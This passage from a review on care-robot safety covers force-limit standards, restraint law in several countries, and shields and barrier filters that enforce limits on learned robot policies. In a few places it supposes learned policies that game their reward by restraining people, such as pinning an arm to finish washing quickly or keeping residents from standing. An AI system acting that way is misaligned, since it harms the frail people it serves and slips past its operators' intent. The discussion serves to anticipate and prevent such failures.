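The 2014 edition gives no exhaustive table of forces that hurt or injure people, because none existed. According to its opening clause, there were no "exhaustive and internationally recognized data" on pain or injury limits for impacts. Researchers had measured how much pressure adults tolerate before feeling pain, but they can't ethically injure volunteers to find injury limits, and frail people are the hardest group to test. Later editions may include fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women, according to the introduction.

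Manufacturers therefore have to find their own numbers. If they take numbers from another source, the standard requires them to validate that they are appropriate. It also warns that the measurements in two standards it cites, on safe distances and ergonomics, may not suit elderly people and children.

Industrial robot standards are an obvious source to borrow from. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) describes ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, as the first comprehensive framework for people and industrial robots working side by side. It set limits on force, pressure and speed. The industrial standard has since incorporated the specification, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) is the current edition of the part on robot applications and work cells.

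ISO/TS 15066 allows lasting contact forces of up to 150 newtons on the neck, 160 on the forearm and 110 on the abdomen. The neck limit applies to the muscles at the side and back. Designers are supposed to prevent contact with the throat wherever reasonably practicable. The accompanying pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

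These figures are a poor fit for the woman in the cardigan for several reasons. The first is that industrial and service robots operate around different people. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early working draft from April 2026 on requirements common to both kinds of robot, describes an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access. Service robots may have users of any age or ability.

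Pain is also a less useful warning in a frail body. In a healthy adult, pain normally begins well before injury, so a limit set at the onset of pain leaves a margin, but that margin may be small or absent in someone with fragile bones. A heel-strike force of 36% of body weight is suspected of breaking one exoskeleton user's heels. For a 60 kg person, that is about 210 newtons, close to the 220 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 allows on the thigh. The comparison is crude because it involves different body parts, but it suggests that a limit for healthy workers might give frail users little protection. Some users also can't feel pain or can't report it.

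A factory robot might occasionally bump a worker, but a dressing robot touches the same skin every day and drags cloth across it. A limit on peak force would not prevent the skin tears and pressure sores this can cause. Thin skin can tear when something pulls it sideways, even if the force pressing into it is low, and pressure sores come from modest pressure over a long time.

Care researchers have started to use lower limits. The benchmark by He and colleagues starts from pain thresholds well below the industrial limits and allows only 35% of each. This is a sensible precaution, but the researchers chose the 35% as a safety margin rather than deriving it from measurements on people in their eighties.

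### The second edition

ISO has been revising the standard. In June 2026, the status page for ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* listed the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase. Intertek, a testing company, has since called it "EN ISO 13482:2026" on the page for its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The page has no publication date, and a testing company might use the expected year in advance, so this doesn't confirm that the new edition has been published.

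The best guide to its content is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that national standards bodies voted on between August and November 2024. The final text may differ.

The draft covers service robots for both personal and professional use. It explicitly includes stationary robots, so it covers a dressing arm on a stand unless the arm is a medical device. It also applies to robots with several intended uses if at least one falls within its scope. That could matter for home humanoids, whose makers may sell them for housework, companionship and help with getting up.

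The draft drops person carriers and has no requirements for transporting people with service robots, which seems to leave a gap for care robots. If a humanoid lifted someone out of bed and carried them to the bathroom, the standard might cover everything it did except carrying the person.

Wearable robots now have their own clause, about ten pages long. It covers loss of power, putting the robot on and taking it off, assistance that pushes a joint past its range, and movements that don't match the wearer's. Several of these hazards match problems in the accident records. For example, the exoskeleton in Winfield and colleagues' staged accident stiffened when its power failed. The draft also defines a low-power wearable robot as one that its user can overpower. This could help with the refusal ban, because a robot that the woman can push away doesn't have to recognise that she is refusing.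 The protection depends on her strength, and a robot that a nurse can overpower may still be too strong for a patient.

The draft's most important change for fixed limits is probably Annex C, which covers the performance of safety functions. The annex is normative, so a manufacturer has to follow it to conform. It runs to about 17 pages, compared with about two for the corresponding subclause in the 2014 edition. The draft bases the required level of performance on severity, the probability of occurrence and the possibility of avoidance, and a separate annex works through an example. The draft also adds a subclause on moving a robot in an emergency, such as when a person has to be freed from a locked arm. This topic had no heading of its own in 2014.

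The draft seems to change less on force. It replaces the 2014 edition's "safety-related force limit" with "hazardous force", defined as a force that creates an unacceptable risk. Neither definition contains a number, and both leave the manufacturer to decide what is unacceptable. The draft drops the earlier remarks about missing data and about fuller figures in future editions. It keeps the warning that measurements may not suit elderly people and children, so that problem evidently remains.

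### Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision misses the main problem. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he argues that safety in the home is not a fixed property of the machine, because the robot changes what the person does, and the person changes what the robot perceives and does next.

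For example, when a robot dressing a woman pulls on her sleeve, she may stiffen because the pull is uncomfortable, which raises the force. If the robot's policy treats the extra resistance as friction and the robot pulls harder, she stiffens more. Each of the robot's movements might stay under the force limit while the interaction gets steadily worse.

Lee accepts that the standard acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behavior and incorrect autonomous decisions, but objects that it has no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement mechanisms for them. Designers can't avoid the problem by narrowing the conditions of use, as they would in a factory, because children, visitors, clutter and unsteady residents are normal in a home. He also objects that older adults, the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard, even though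 writing it involves deciding whose way of moving counts as normal.

ISO has no inspectors, and enforcement is up to regulators and courts. The standard also covers more of the relationship between person and robot than the criticism suggests. Even the 2014 edition requires manufacturers to consider users' physical condition and people's unexpected movements. The 2024 draft has subclauses on verifying autonomous decisions, and its clause on wearable robots covers uncoordinated motion between the robot and the wearer, which is the sort of hazard Lee describes. ISO has also published two technical reports to accompany the 2014 edition, one on safety-related test methods and the other, ISO (2019), with guidance on close interaction and contact.

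The best argument against binding numbers is that they would be premature. Nobody has good data on how robots injure frail people or how frail people react to robots. A committee that set a limit would have to guess, and manufacturers would design up to that limit and treat compliance as proof of safety. A duty to assess the risk to the actual users is vaguer, but the assessments can improve as evidence arrives.

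This is a good argument against a universal force limit. It is weaker against Lee's wider point, because a standard can set criteria for behavior without injury data. It could require, for example, that a dressing robot stop pulling within a second of the user drawing back, in 95% of trials with people over 75. Hao and colleagues' robot, which could pull for about ten seconds without progress, might well fail this test. At present the manufacturer both writes the criterion and tests against it, and the technical reports are non-binding guidance.

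Others see a similar gap. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE working group of more than 60 people has called for guidelines on safe interaction with humanoids, including behavior that people can interpret. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety and paid less attention to standards and social questions.

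A criterion of this kind would also make Lee's question about representation hard to avoid, because the committee would have to decide how far an arm must move before it counts as drawing back. Someone with a strong tremor would want a high threshold so the robot could finish the job, while someone whose carers had often dressed them against their will might want the robot to stop at the first twitch.

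## When does a robot restrain the person it is helping?

Care staff who dress a woman against her will may be restraining her. Lawmakers regulated restraint long before dressing robots existed, and they had hands, belts and locked doors in mind, so applying the rules to a robot arm takes some interpretation. Countries differ on whether restraint depends on what a device does to the person or on what someone meant it to do, and on whether the rules apply in private homes.

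### The American nursing home rule

Nursing homes in the United States must keep residents free from physical restraints that staff impose for discipline or convenience and that the resident's medical symptoms do not require (eCFR, *§ 483.12 Freedom from abuse, neglect, and exploitation*). A companion regulation, 42 CFR 483.10, makes this freedom a resident's right. When symptoms do require a restraint, the home must use the least restrictive one for the least time and document its ongoing re-evaluation of the need.

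Inspectors apply the rule using guidance from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the two main public health insurance programs. The restraint guidance, known as F604, is in CMS's *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Appendix PP* (2025), issued in April. CMS replaced that document in July 2025, making technical changes that did not change F604. CMS's *Revision History for LTC Survey Process Documents and Files* (2026) lists no later edition of the appendix up to mid-August 2026.

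A physical restraint, in this guidance, can be a hold by hand, a device, a piece of equipment or a material. It has to meet all of these criteria:

- It is attached or adjacent to the resident's body.
- The resident cannot easily remove it.
- It restricts the resident's freedom of movement or normal access to their own body.

"Easily" means that the resident can take the device off on purpose, in the same way that staff put it on. Freedom of movement covers any change in the position of the body, or part of it, that the person can physically control. Whether a device is a restraint therefore depends on the resident as well as the device. For example, a lap belt restrains a resident who can't undo the buckle but not one who can.

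The guidance counts an action as convenience if it changes the resident's behavior so that they need less effort or care and it isn't in their best interest, even if nobody intends this. In one of CMS's examples, staff sat a man in a beanbag chair every afternoon while they looked after other residents. He could walk but couldn't get out of the chair, and he told the inspector that he felt humiliated. The staff had not recognized the chair as a restraint, and CMS classes the case as actual harm.

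A learned policy could do the same thing. If designers reward a washing robot for finishing quickly, it may learn to pin the resident's arm, because a still arm is quicker to wash. No one would have chosen that, but the effect would match the definition of convenience, and the guidance makes the home responsible for knowing how its devices affect residents.

A resident can refuse a restraint or withdraw her agreement at any time, but neither she nor her family can authorise one that doesn't treat a medical symptom. A risk of falling generally doesn't count as a medical symptom. CMS finds no evidence that restraints prevent falls, and notes that people who fall while restrained often suffer worse injuries. This matters for robots because preventing falls is probably the most attractive reason to let one keep somebody in a chair.

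### England after the 2026 judgment

In English law, section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects carers from liability when they act in the best interests of someone who lacks the capacity to make the decision in question. Section 6 limits that protection when the carer restrains the person. Restraint means using or threatening force to do something the person resists, or restricting their liberty of movement whether or not they resist. The carer must reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and it must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. If the person has capacity and refuses, section 5 does not protect the carer, and touching the person anyway can be battery.

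The threshold for restraint is low. The official explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give pulling someone away from a road and fastening a car seat belt as examples. They add that the carer must reduce the restraint if the risk diminishes. But section 6 covers only acts "intended to restrain", so it might not cover the beanbag chair.

Restraint that goes far enough becomes a deprivation of liberty, which needs formal authorisation. The Act ties that term to Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. From 2014, under the UK Supreme Court's *Cheshire West* decision, anyone who lacked capacity to agree to their care counted as deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court judges unanimously overruled that test.

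Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, summarise the new test for deprivation of liberty. A court now looks at the type, duration, effects and manner of the restrictions together, and asks how close they come to confinement in a prison cell. There must also be coercion. Someone who lacks legal capacity can still consent if they have a basic understanding of their living circumstances and show that they accept them. Restrictions in a person's own home have to be more severe to meet the test, such as restraint combined with medication and seclusion.

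A single hold by a robot is therefore very unlikely to deprive anyone of their liberty, but a robot that kept a woman indoors every day over her protests might. Her objections would carry a lot of weight. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) lists pushing staff away during care as a form of objection, and warns that compliance does not automatically mean consent. A woman who has learned that the robot's arm carries on regardless may stop pushing, and a robot that counted only pushes would then mistake her compliance for consent.

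The judgment also leaves a gap in protection for some of the people most likely to depend on robots. The court held that people too profoundly disabled to conceive of leaving are not deprived of liberty, because no one is preventing them from doing anything. Section 6 still protects them, whether or not they resist.

Judges have been working out what protects people whose restrictions fall below the new threshold for a deprivation of liberty. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) describes the case of twin sisters in this position. Their lawyer argued that someone independent of the state should check whether the restrictions stayed proportionate. The judge disagreed and relied on existing duties to review care plans and provide advocates. If a council arranged for a robot in someone's home, the same kind of review would probably cover its settings.

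These rules may change again. The Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards still govern authorisation in hospitals and care homes, and courts handle it elsewhere. The government had been expected to consult on a replacement scheme during 2026, according to *The Supreme Court redefines how the right to liberty applies*, an analysis by the human rights charity BIHR. The health department updated its guidance on 22 September.

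### Australia and Japan

Australia's Aged Care Act 2024, in force since November 2025, regulates "restrictive practices", meaning anything that has the effect of restricting a person's rights or freedom of movement. These include mechanical restraint, which is the use of a device to prevent, restrict or subdue someone's movement, and environmental restraint, which limits their free access to any part of their surroundings, including objects and activities. Under the aged care rules, a practice counts as either kind of restraint only if its main purpose is to influence the person's behavior. Devices with a therapeutic purpose don't count as mechanical restraint.

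The 2018 rules for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) define mechanical restraint in much the same way, but they count environmental restraint regardless of its purpose. A robot that keeps a disabled man out of his kitchen could therefore be restraining him even if it does so only because the floor is wet. Both sets of rules allow restrictive practices only as a last resort, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest time. The disability rules also require them to follow a behavior support plan written for the individual.

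Japan bans physical restraint in services covered by its long-term care insurance, except in an unavoidable emergency that threatens the life or body of the user or someone else. Under the health ministry's 2001 guide to eliminating restraint, an emergency qualifies only if the danger is imminent, no alternative is available, and the restraint is temporary. Staff must record how and for how long they restrained the person, the person's condition, and why the restraint was unavoidable. The guide's examples of restraint include wheelchair belts, chairs that stop someone standing up, and rails all around a bed.

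### Which rules apply in a private home

Most of these rules bind organisations that provide care, so they reach a private home only if such an organisation is involved.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Do they apply in a private home? |
|---|---|---|
| US nursing home regulations | Nursing homes certified for Medicare or Medicaid | No |
| England, section 6 | Anyone caring for a person who lacks capacity, including family | Yes |
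| England, Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards | Hospitals, care homes and councils | No, a court has to authorise it instead |
| Australia, aged care | Registered aged care providers | The detailed conditions are for residential care homes |
| Australia, disability | Registered NDIS providers | Yes, if the provider delivers support there |
| Japan, long-term care insurance | Insured care services | Yes, for home-visit services and equipment rental since April 2024 |

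The Japanese extension is unusual because it covers firms that rent out care equipment, and many families would probably get a robot by renting one. A family that buys its own robot in the United States, Australia or Japan would mostly be outside these rules, and only the general law on assault, false imprisonment and abuse would apply.

Section 6 would apply to an English family, but it isn't clear to whom. It refers to a person who restrains someone and reasonably believes the restraint is necessary. A robot has no beliefs in the legal sense, so a court would have to find a human whose belief counts. Suppose a daughter starts the washing program and leaves the room, and ten minutes later the robot tightens its grip because her father pulls away. She believes he needs a wash, but she has no belief about the grip because she doesn't know about it. The manufacturer's engineers may have known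 that the robot could grip harder, but they have never met him. Section 6 doesn't settle whose act this is, or whether anyone intended it.

### Five robot actions

Holding a limb still during washing is the most common of these situations, and whether it counts as restraint depends mainly on whether the person is trying to move. CMS considers only movement that the person can control, so supporting a paralysed arm does not count. Steadying a tremor is probably acceptable if the person can still draw the arm out. If they can't, the grip meets every part of the American definition, and CMS lists holding down a resident who resists care as an example. In England, overcoming the person's resistance is force under section 6, so the wash would have to be necessary to prevent harm. Cleaning a soiled wound might meet that test, but a routine morning wash probably wouldn't. The Australian position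 is less clear because the hold is mainly meant to get the arm clean, though a regulator could reply that the robot is also trying to change the person's behaviour.

A wheelchair that will not move fits the American definition badly, because the guidance was written for belts and trays that keep a person in a chair, not for a chair that stays still. If the user can stand up and walk away, the chair does not restrain her. If she can't, the chair is next to her body, she can't remove it, and it stops her going anywhere. To count it as a restraint, though, an inspector would have to accept that driving is a movement of her body. The question is easier to answer under English law. A chair that someone has set to stay in the lounge restricts her liberty of movement, even if she never complains. A chair that brakes before a wall also limits where she can go, but it's hard to say that anyone intended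 to restrain her. Under the Australian disability rules, a chair that won't enter the garden looks like environmental restraint. The same question would arise for the research wheelchairs that override their drivers.

A robot standing in a doorway usually isn't physically restraining a resident of an American nursing home, because it isn't attached or adjacent to her. It would be if it stood so close to her chair that she couldn't rise, since CMS treats pushing a chair up against a wall as restraint. Blocking the door is closer to involuntary seclusion, which the same regulation forbids outright. In one example CMS gives inspectors, a nurse aide took a man who had insulted her to an unused shower room and stood outside until he was quiet. Under English law, the robot would be restraining the resident if someone had told it to keep her in. It might not be depriving her of liberty, though,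 because the UK Supreme Court described locking care home doors to protect people who would otherwise wander into the street as a fairly limited restriction.

Suppose, though, that the robot stops in the doorway because her coming close triggered its protective stop. She is just as stuck, even though a safety engineer would count the stop as a success. A definition based on effects could count this as restraint, while one based on intention probably wouldn't.

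An exoskeleton is attached to the body, so if the wearer cannot take it off alone, whether it restrains her depends on whether it restricts her movement. While it helps her walk, it gives her movement that she would otherwise lack. If it stops with the knees locked, or prevents her from sitting, it restricts movements that she might have managed without it. American inspectors test whether a resident can remove a device by having staff ask her to release it, without telling her how. In one example, staff thought a woman could undo her wheelchair seat belt but had never assessed this, and CMS treats that as a deficiency even though she had never tried to get up. A home that straps residents into exoskeletons would be wise to carry out the same test. It would be harder to call a user restrained if she could overpower the device, as the draft revision of ISO 13482 envisages for some wearable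 robots. Australia's exception for therapeutic devices would probably cover rehabilitation, but it might not cover leaving someone in a locked exoskeleton so that she doesn't wander.

CMS accepts that an alarm can restrain a resident without physically holding her. Its guidance covers pads, clips and infrared beams that sound when a resident moves. If she becomes afraid to move in case she sets one off, the alarm may have the effect of a restraint for her, though it might not for somebody else. English law is harder to apply, because the alarm uses no force and staff may have installed it only to know when to come. A care robot could have the same effect by driving up to her and telling her to sit down whenever she leans forward. It could do this without breaking a force limit or a rule against blocking her path, so somebody has to notice that she has stopped getting up.

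### Uniform limits and individual assessment

A manufacturer sets an interlock once for every robot it sells, but restraint law requires decisions about restraint to be made for each person and reviewed over time. CMS expects a nursing home to identify the resident's medical symptom, show that it tried less restrictive alternatives, and record how long the restraint will last, who may apply it and how often staff will release it. Two residents with the same symptom may need different treatment. In England, the duty to reduce restraint as the risk falls means that a lawful setting may become unlawful within months.

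*Experiencing the ‘necessary element’ of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes an English court case about whether a woman known as TW was deprived of her liberty in a care home. A very experienced assessor concluded that she was not, but the assessor had been unable to engage with TW. The council's own social worker gave evidence that TW's real situation was different, and the council eventually took a neutral stance. The judge stressed that every such case depends on its own facts. If an expert can misjudge restrictions because she couldn't talk to the person, an engineer who sets them years earlier for thousands of strangers has little chance of getting them right.

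This conflict arises with interlocks that limit the person, such as a wheelchair that stops at the front door or a bed rail that can't be lowered at night. Most interlocks limit only the robot. A cap on how hard a dressing arm may press takes no freedom from the person being dressed, so no one needs to assess her before applying it. But a force limit can become a restraint if it trips and leaves the gripper locked round her wrist.

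One answer is to keep the mechanism fixed but let a care team choose the setting. The wheelchair's controller could enforce a boundary the team had agreed for one person, and the setting could expire after a month unless someone renewed it. The robot would still be unable to drive past the boundary, but people who know the user would continue to make the assessment. Busy staff may still renew the setting without a real review. If they forget to renew it, a default of no restriction at least ensures that the person isn't left restrained, though it also removes a protection she may need.

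A care home still has a duty to assess when a robot's constraints are learned. A learned policy could adapt to each user, and might relax as someone grew steadier on her feet. But the home has to document why it restrains her and what it tried first, and a change in a neural network's weights doesn't provide those reasons. If the policy becomes stricter and nobody notices, the home may be restraining a resident without knowing it. An adaptive policy is more useful when it proposes changes for a nurse to approve.

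A flat ban on holding a person who resists fits much better. All four countries presume against such holds, so a uniform rule is right nearly every time. The robot also doesn't have to make judgements it is in no position to make. Under English law, a human carer facing a refusal has to consider whether the person has capacity, whether washing is in her best interests and whether force is proportionate. A robot that lets go and calls a carer can leave these judgements to them. Since the 2026 judgment, even the objections of someone without legal capacity carry weight, which makes letting go more clearly the right default.

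The exceptions are narrow. In the United States, staff may restrain a resident who is in imminent danger because of violent behavior, such as attacking others. They must treat restraint as a last resort, monitor the person directly throughout, get a practitioner's order during the restraint or immediately after it, and stop as soon as the danger ends. CMS also distinguishes briefly holding a resident to provide immediate medical care in an emergency from pinning a confused resident's arms and legs to finish routine care. Japan's conditions are similarly strict. Most of these duties require a person in the room, who could restrain the resident instead of the robot.

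A robot banned from ever holding someone against resistance could not make some rescues. English law lets a carer pull someone away from traffic, whereas this robot would have to let the person walk on. That matters most for people who live alone, because no one else is there to act. But allowing restraint is only useful if the robot can tell a real emergency from an ordinary risk, and a false alarm means gripping a frightened person for no reason. Until robots can make that distinction reliably, the ban seems better for most users.

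The ban also needs careful wording, because "never hold a resisting person" would be dangerous if an engineer implemented it literally. If a woman starts to struggle while a robot is lifting her out of bed, opening its arms at once would drop her. The robot should stop moving her where she doesn't want to go, but keep supporting her weight until she is safely down. A better rule is never to use a hold to continue the task, and to release the person by the quickest safe route. An interlock can enforce this only if it can detect both resistance and safe support, and protest is still hard to tell from spasm.

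### Could a protective robot become authoritarian?

In *Granny and the robots* (2012), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield discuss six ethical problems with robots in the care of older people, including the loss of personal liberty. They warn against moving too quickly to physical intervention, even though a robot that prevents accidents may seem obviously beneficial.

The Sharkeys begin with help that few would object to, such as a robot turning off a cooker that someone has left on. If the robot may do that to prevent harm, it seems natural to let it act on other dangers it foresees, such as an older person climbing onto a chair to reach a cupboard. The robot might then restrain her. Each extension looks reasonable given the last, but the robot could end up deciding which risks an adult may take in her own home. The Sharkeys call this a slope towards authoritarian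 robotics. They also doubt that a robot could tell dangerous activities from safe ones well enough to be trusted with this power.

A slippery slope argument is convincing only if there is reason to expect the slide, and the history of restraint gives one. Staff who put belts on residents usually described them as protection from falls, and CMS still tells inspectors to consider whether the real reason is a shortage of staff. If well-meaning carers came to treat tying people to chairs as normal, a company could come to treat a robot blocking a doorway as normal too, especially after a customer's family sues over a fall that the robot could have prevented. Designers could also build a robot that restrains people without meaning to, because a policy rewarded for reducing falls may learn to keep people from standing up.

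The main reply is that robots can also increase freedom. Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson had already argued in *Robot caregivers* (2010) that the right robots could expand what people can do and make them less dependent on human carers. The Sharkeys accept part of this, since a robot that helps someone stay at home may delay a move into an institution with far more restrictions. A woman who would otherwise live behind a locked door might be freer overall with a robot that occasionally blocked the stairs. This argument is strong when the institution really is the alternative, but weaker if her family could have made the stairs safe by fitting a handrail.

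In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014), Tom Sorell and Heather Draper give autonomy priority among the values that should guide the design of care robots, and argue that older adults are as entitled to take risks as anyone else. On this view, a robot may warn or persuade a competent person, but it shouldn't coerce her for her own good. This sets a clear limit on intervention. The robot may turn off the cooker if she has agreed to that, and it may tell her that a chair looks unsteady, but it may not hold her down. Designers can build that limit as a fixed ban on holding or blocking people, so the robot doesn't need to estimate how dangerous the chair is.

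This reply works best for someone who understands the risk. A man with advanced dementia who walks out into the snow in his pyjamas isn't making the kind of choice that Sorell and Draper want to protect, and English law would let a carer stop him if the response was proportionate. The Sharkeys' worry about judgement is hardest to answer in his case, because the robot would have to recognise that he is confused and not just going out to fetch the newspaper. Instead of restraining him, it could wake his wife or tell a neighbour that the door is open. If nobody comes, a robot that is banned from restraining anyone will let him go, and a designer who adds an exception for people like him has to decide how the robot will recognise them.

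## How can a fixed limit be enforced around a learned policy?

A ban on holding people or pressing their necks only works if something stops the robot's policy from breaking it. No one can read through a neural network to check that it will comply, so engineers usually leave the policy unchanged and add a shield that checks each action it proposes. Some shields look the action up in a precomputed table of safe choices. Others calculate, many times a second, how fast the robot may approach whatever it has to avoid.

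### Working out the safe actions in advance

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such a program will try harmful actions while it learns, and nothing guarantees that it will give them up afterwards. The method has four steps:

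1. Engineers write a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings.
2. They state a safety rule in formal logic.
3. An algorithm finds every situation from which the robot can keep to the rule indefinitely, and the actions that keep it there.
4. While the robot runs, the shield blocks or replaces any other action.

For a dressing robot, the model might record the gripper's position and speed, the tension in the sleeve and the position of the person's head, all in coarse steps. It can leave out irrelevant details, such as the cardigan's color, but it has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real robot and person might do.

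The algorithm treats the third step as a game in which the robot picks an action and the surroundings then produce the worst outcome the model allows. It first marks every situation that breaks the rule. It then marks any situation in which every available action could lead to a marked situation, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to mark, at which point the unmarked situations are safe.

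Working backwards catches dangers that a simple threshold would miss. Suppose the gripper must stay 10 cm from a face. It is 12 cm away, moving closer at 0.4 m/s, and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 4 cm to stop and has only 2 cm, so it will break the rule whatever the policy does next. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) extend the method to limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which people feel as a jolt). They prove that a shield must store the last two positions to limit acceleration and the last three to limit jerk.

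A rule can also depend on what happened earlier. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A designer could write the ban on ignoring a refusal in the same form: once the woman has said no, the robot must not pull until she or a carer restarts it. The shield could enforce this every time once something had registered the refusal, but it wouldn't help the robot hear her or tell a protest from a spasm.

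The shield can act before the policy chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterwards, by replacing a forbidden choice. The replacement might be braking or the safe action the policy rates highest. Either way, the proof covers the model, the rule and the shield but not the policy, so a manufacturer could retrain the policy every week without redoing the proof.

Building the model is the hard part of shielding. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) say that researchers seldom use shields because building the model takes expertise in formal methods and the tools have been awkward to use. Their software generates the model automatically for a set of simple grid worlds, but a stiff arm in a sleeve is much harder to model.

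### "Never" and "with probability at most p"

The original kind of shield guarantees that the robot will never break the rule, provided that the model is right. To do this, it has to block every action that has any chance of leading to harm. A person can lurch forward at any moment, so a shield for a care robot might block nearly every useful action.

The alternative is to accept a small probability of harm. In an example from Pranger and Könighofer, the shield allows an action if the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 5%, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. But the policy may instead take another small risk at each later step. Twenty actions that each carry an independent 5% risk of harm carry a 64% risk together.

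*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that common probabilistic shields have this weakness. It also proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total probability of harm and leave every acceptable policy unchanged. The proof uses a small example in which the robot is equally likely to face either of two situations. Each offers a risky action that always ends in harm, and the total risk may not exceed 50%, so an acceptable policy can take the risky action in one situation but not both. When the robot reaches one situation, the shield can't detect what the policy would have done in the other, so it has to forbid the risky action in at least one of them. It therefore also blocks a policy that takes the risk only in that situation, which is within the limit.

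One way to limit the total risk is to divide a risk budget among the steps, as *RECREG* does (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026). A policy that acts 15 times a second for two minutes takes 1,800 steps. To keep the chance of harm in one dressing session below 1 in 10,000, an even split would allow each step a risk of about 1 in 18 million, but nobody knows how an older person's arm behaves precisely enough to estimate a risk that small.

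Several recent shields therefore estimate the model from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give each unknown probability a range that is very likely to contain the true value, and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. The shield is strict when there is little data, because the ranges are wide, and becomes less strict as samples accumulate. In their experiments, shields that used a single best estimate for each probability could violate the safety limit.

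*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) relies on a simple backup controller that can return the system to a region it will then never leave. A shield predicts whether the backup could still recover the system, and lets the learned policy act only while recovery is highly probable. Engineers must supply both the backup and the region in advance. That is reasonable for balancing a pole on a cart, one of the test problems, but it's less clear what the backup and region would be for a robot partway through helping someone into a cardigan.

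Other methods do without the guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) train a network to estimate whether a whole stretch of behavior will end safely. In a simulated city, training this network alongside the policy cut violations by 87% compared with the same kind of policy without a shield. Training it beforehand brought violations close to zero.

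| Shield | Promise | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | The robot never breaks the rule | The model includes everything that could happen |
| Goodall and Belardinelli's RECREG, with a known model | The chance of breaking it stays below a chosen limit, even during training | The model's probabilities are exact |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | The same, with a stated level of confidence | The samples come from the setting where the robot will work |
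| Goodall and Belardinelli, with a ready-made backup controller | The same over a chosen period, once the learned model is well calibrated | The backup works, disturbances stay within known bounds and the system responds smoothly |
| Ascari and colleagues | Fewer violations, with no fixed limit | The rules are correct and the sensors have no noise |

Most of these tests took place in simulation, on problems far simpler than dressing someone. The condition about samples is probably the hardest to meet in care, because a model learned from students' arms may be wrong for the people who need the robot, even when its statistical confidence is high.

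### Keeping a hand away from a face

A control barrier function doesn't need a table of situations. It is a formula that measures how far the robot is from breaking a rule, and a filter uses it to correct the policy's commands continuously. For a robot hand that must stay 10 cm from a face, the formula is

h = distance − 0.10 m.

The robot is within the rule while h is zero or more. Instead of waiting for h to reach zero, the filter limits how fast it may shrink:

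rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

The designer chooses α. If α is 2 per second, the gap may close no faster than twice the remaining margin per second. The person's own movement also changes the gap, so it counts towards the limit.

| Gap | Margin (h) | If the person keeps still | If the person leans in at 0.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 20 cm | Approach at up to 0.40 m/s | Approach at up to 0.20 m/s |
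| 15 cm | 5 cm | Approach at up to 0.10 m/s | Back away at 0.10 m/s or more |
| 10 cm | 0 cm | Do not approach | Back away at 0.20 m/s or more |

In the middle row, the gap is allowed to shrink at up to 0.10 m/s. The person is already closing it at 0.20 m/s, so the robot has to back away at 0.10 m/s or faster.

If the person keeps still and the hand starts 30 cm away and moves as fast as the rule permits, it will be 12.7 cm away after one second and 10.4 cm away after two. In theory it never reaches 10 cm. A larger α lets the robot work faster but makes it brake harder. With α at 2, the hand slows at 0.8 m/s² when it is 30 cm away. With α at 10, it could approach at 2 m/s from that distance but would have to slow at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity.

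The filter, like the one Wu and colleagues built, then picks the joint speeds closest to the policy's choice that satisfy the rule. Moving sideways past the face hardly changes the gap, so the filter leaves that part of the motion almost untouched. It therefore disrupts the motion far less than a stop would, and the policy needs no retraining.

The guarantee holds only if the filter has accurate values for the gap and the person's speed, and the arm can reach the commanded speed almost at once and retreat fast enough. If someone's head comes forward at 1.6 m/s when the gap is 15 cm, the rule requires the hand to back away at 1.5 m/s. An arm that can manage only 0.5 m/s would be inside the 10 cm limit in less than a twentieth of a second.

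Researchers have put such filters around large learned models. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) used live camera data to build one for a vision-language-action model, covering the whole arm and anything the gripper is holding. In tests on manipulation tasks with obstacles, the model avoided collisions 23.1% of the time alone and 91.2% of the time with the filter. It also completed more tasks with the filter, which ran in real time on a physical arm while people interfered. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites similar filters, including one whose rules depend on what an object is as well as where it is. However, a collision rate of nearly 9% is far too high for a robot working near someone's face.

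### E2-CARE

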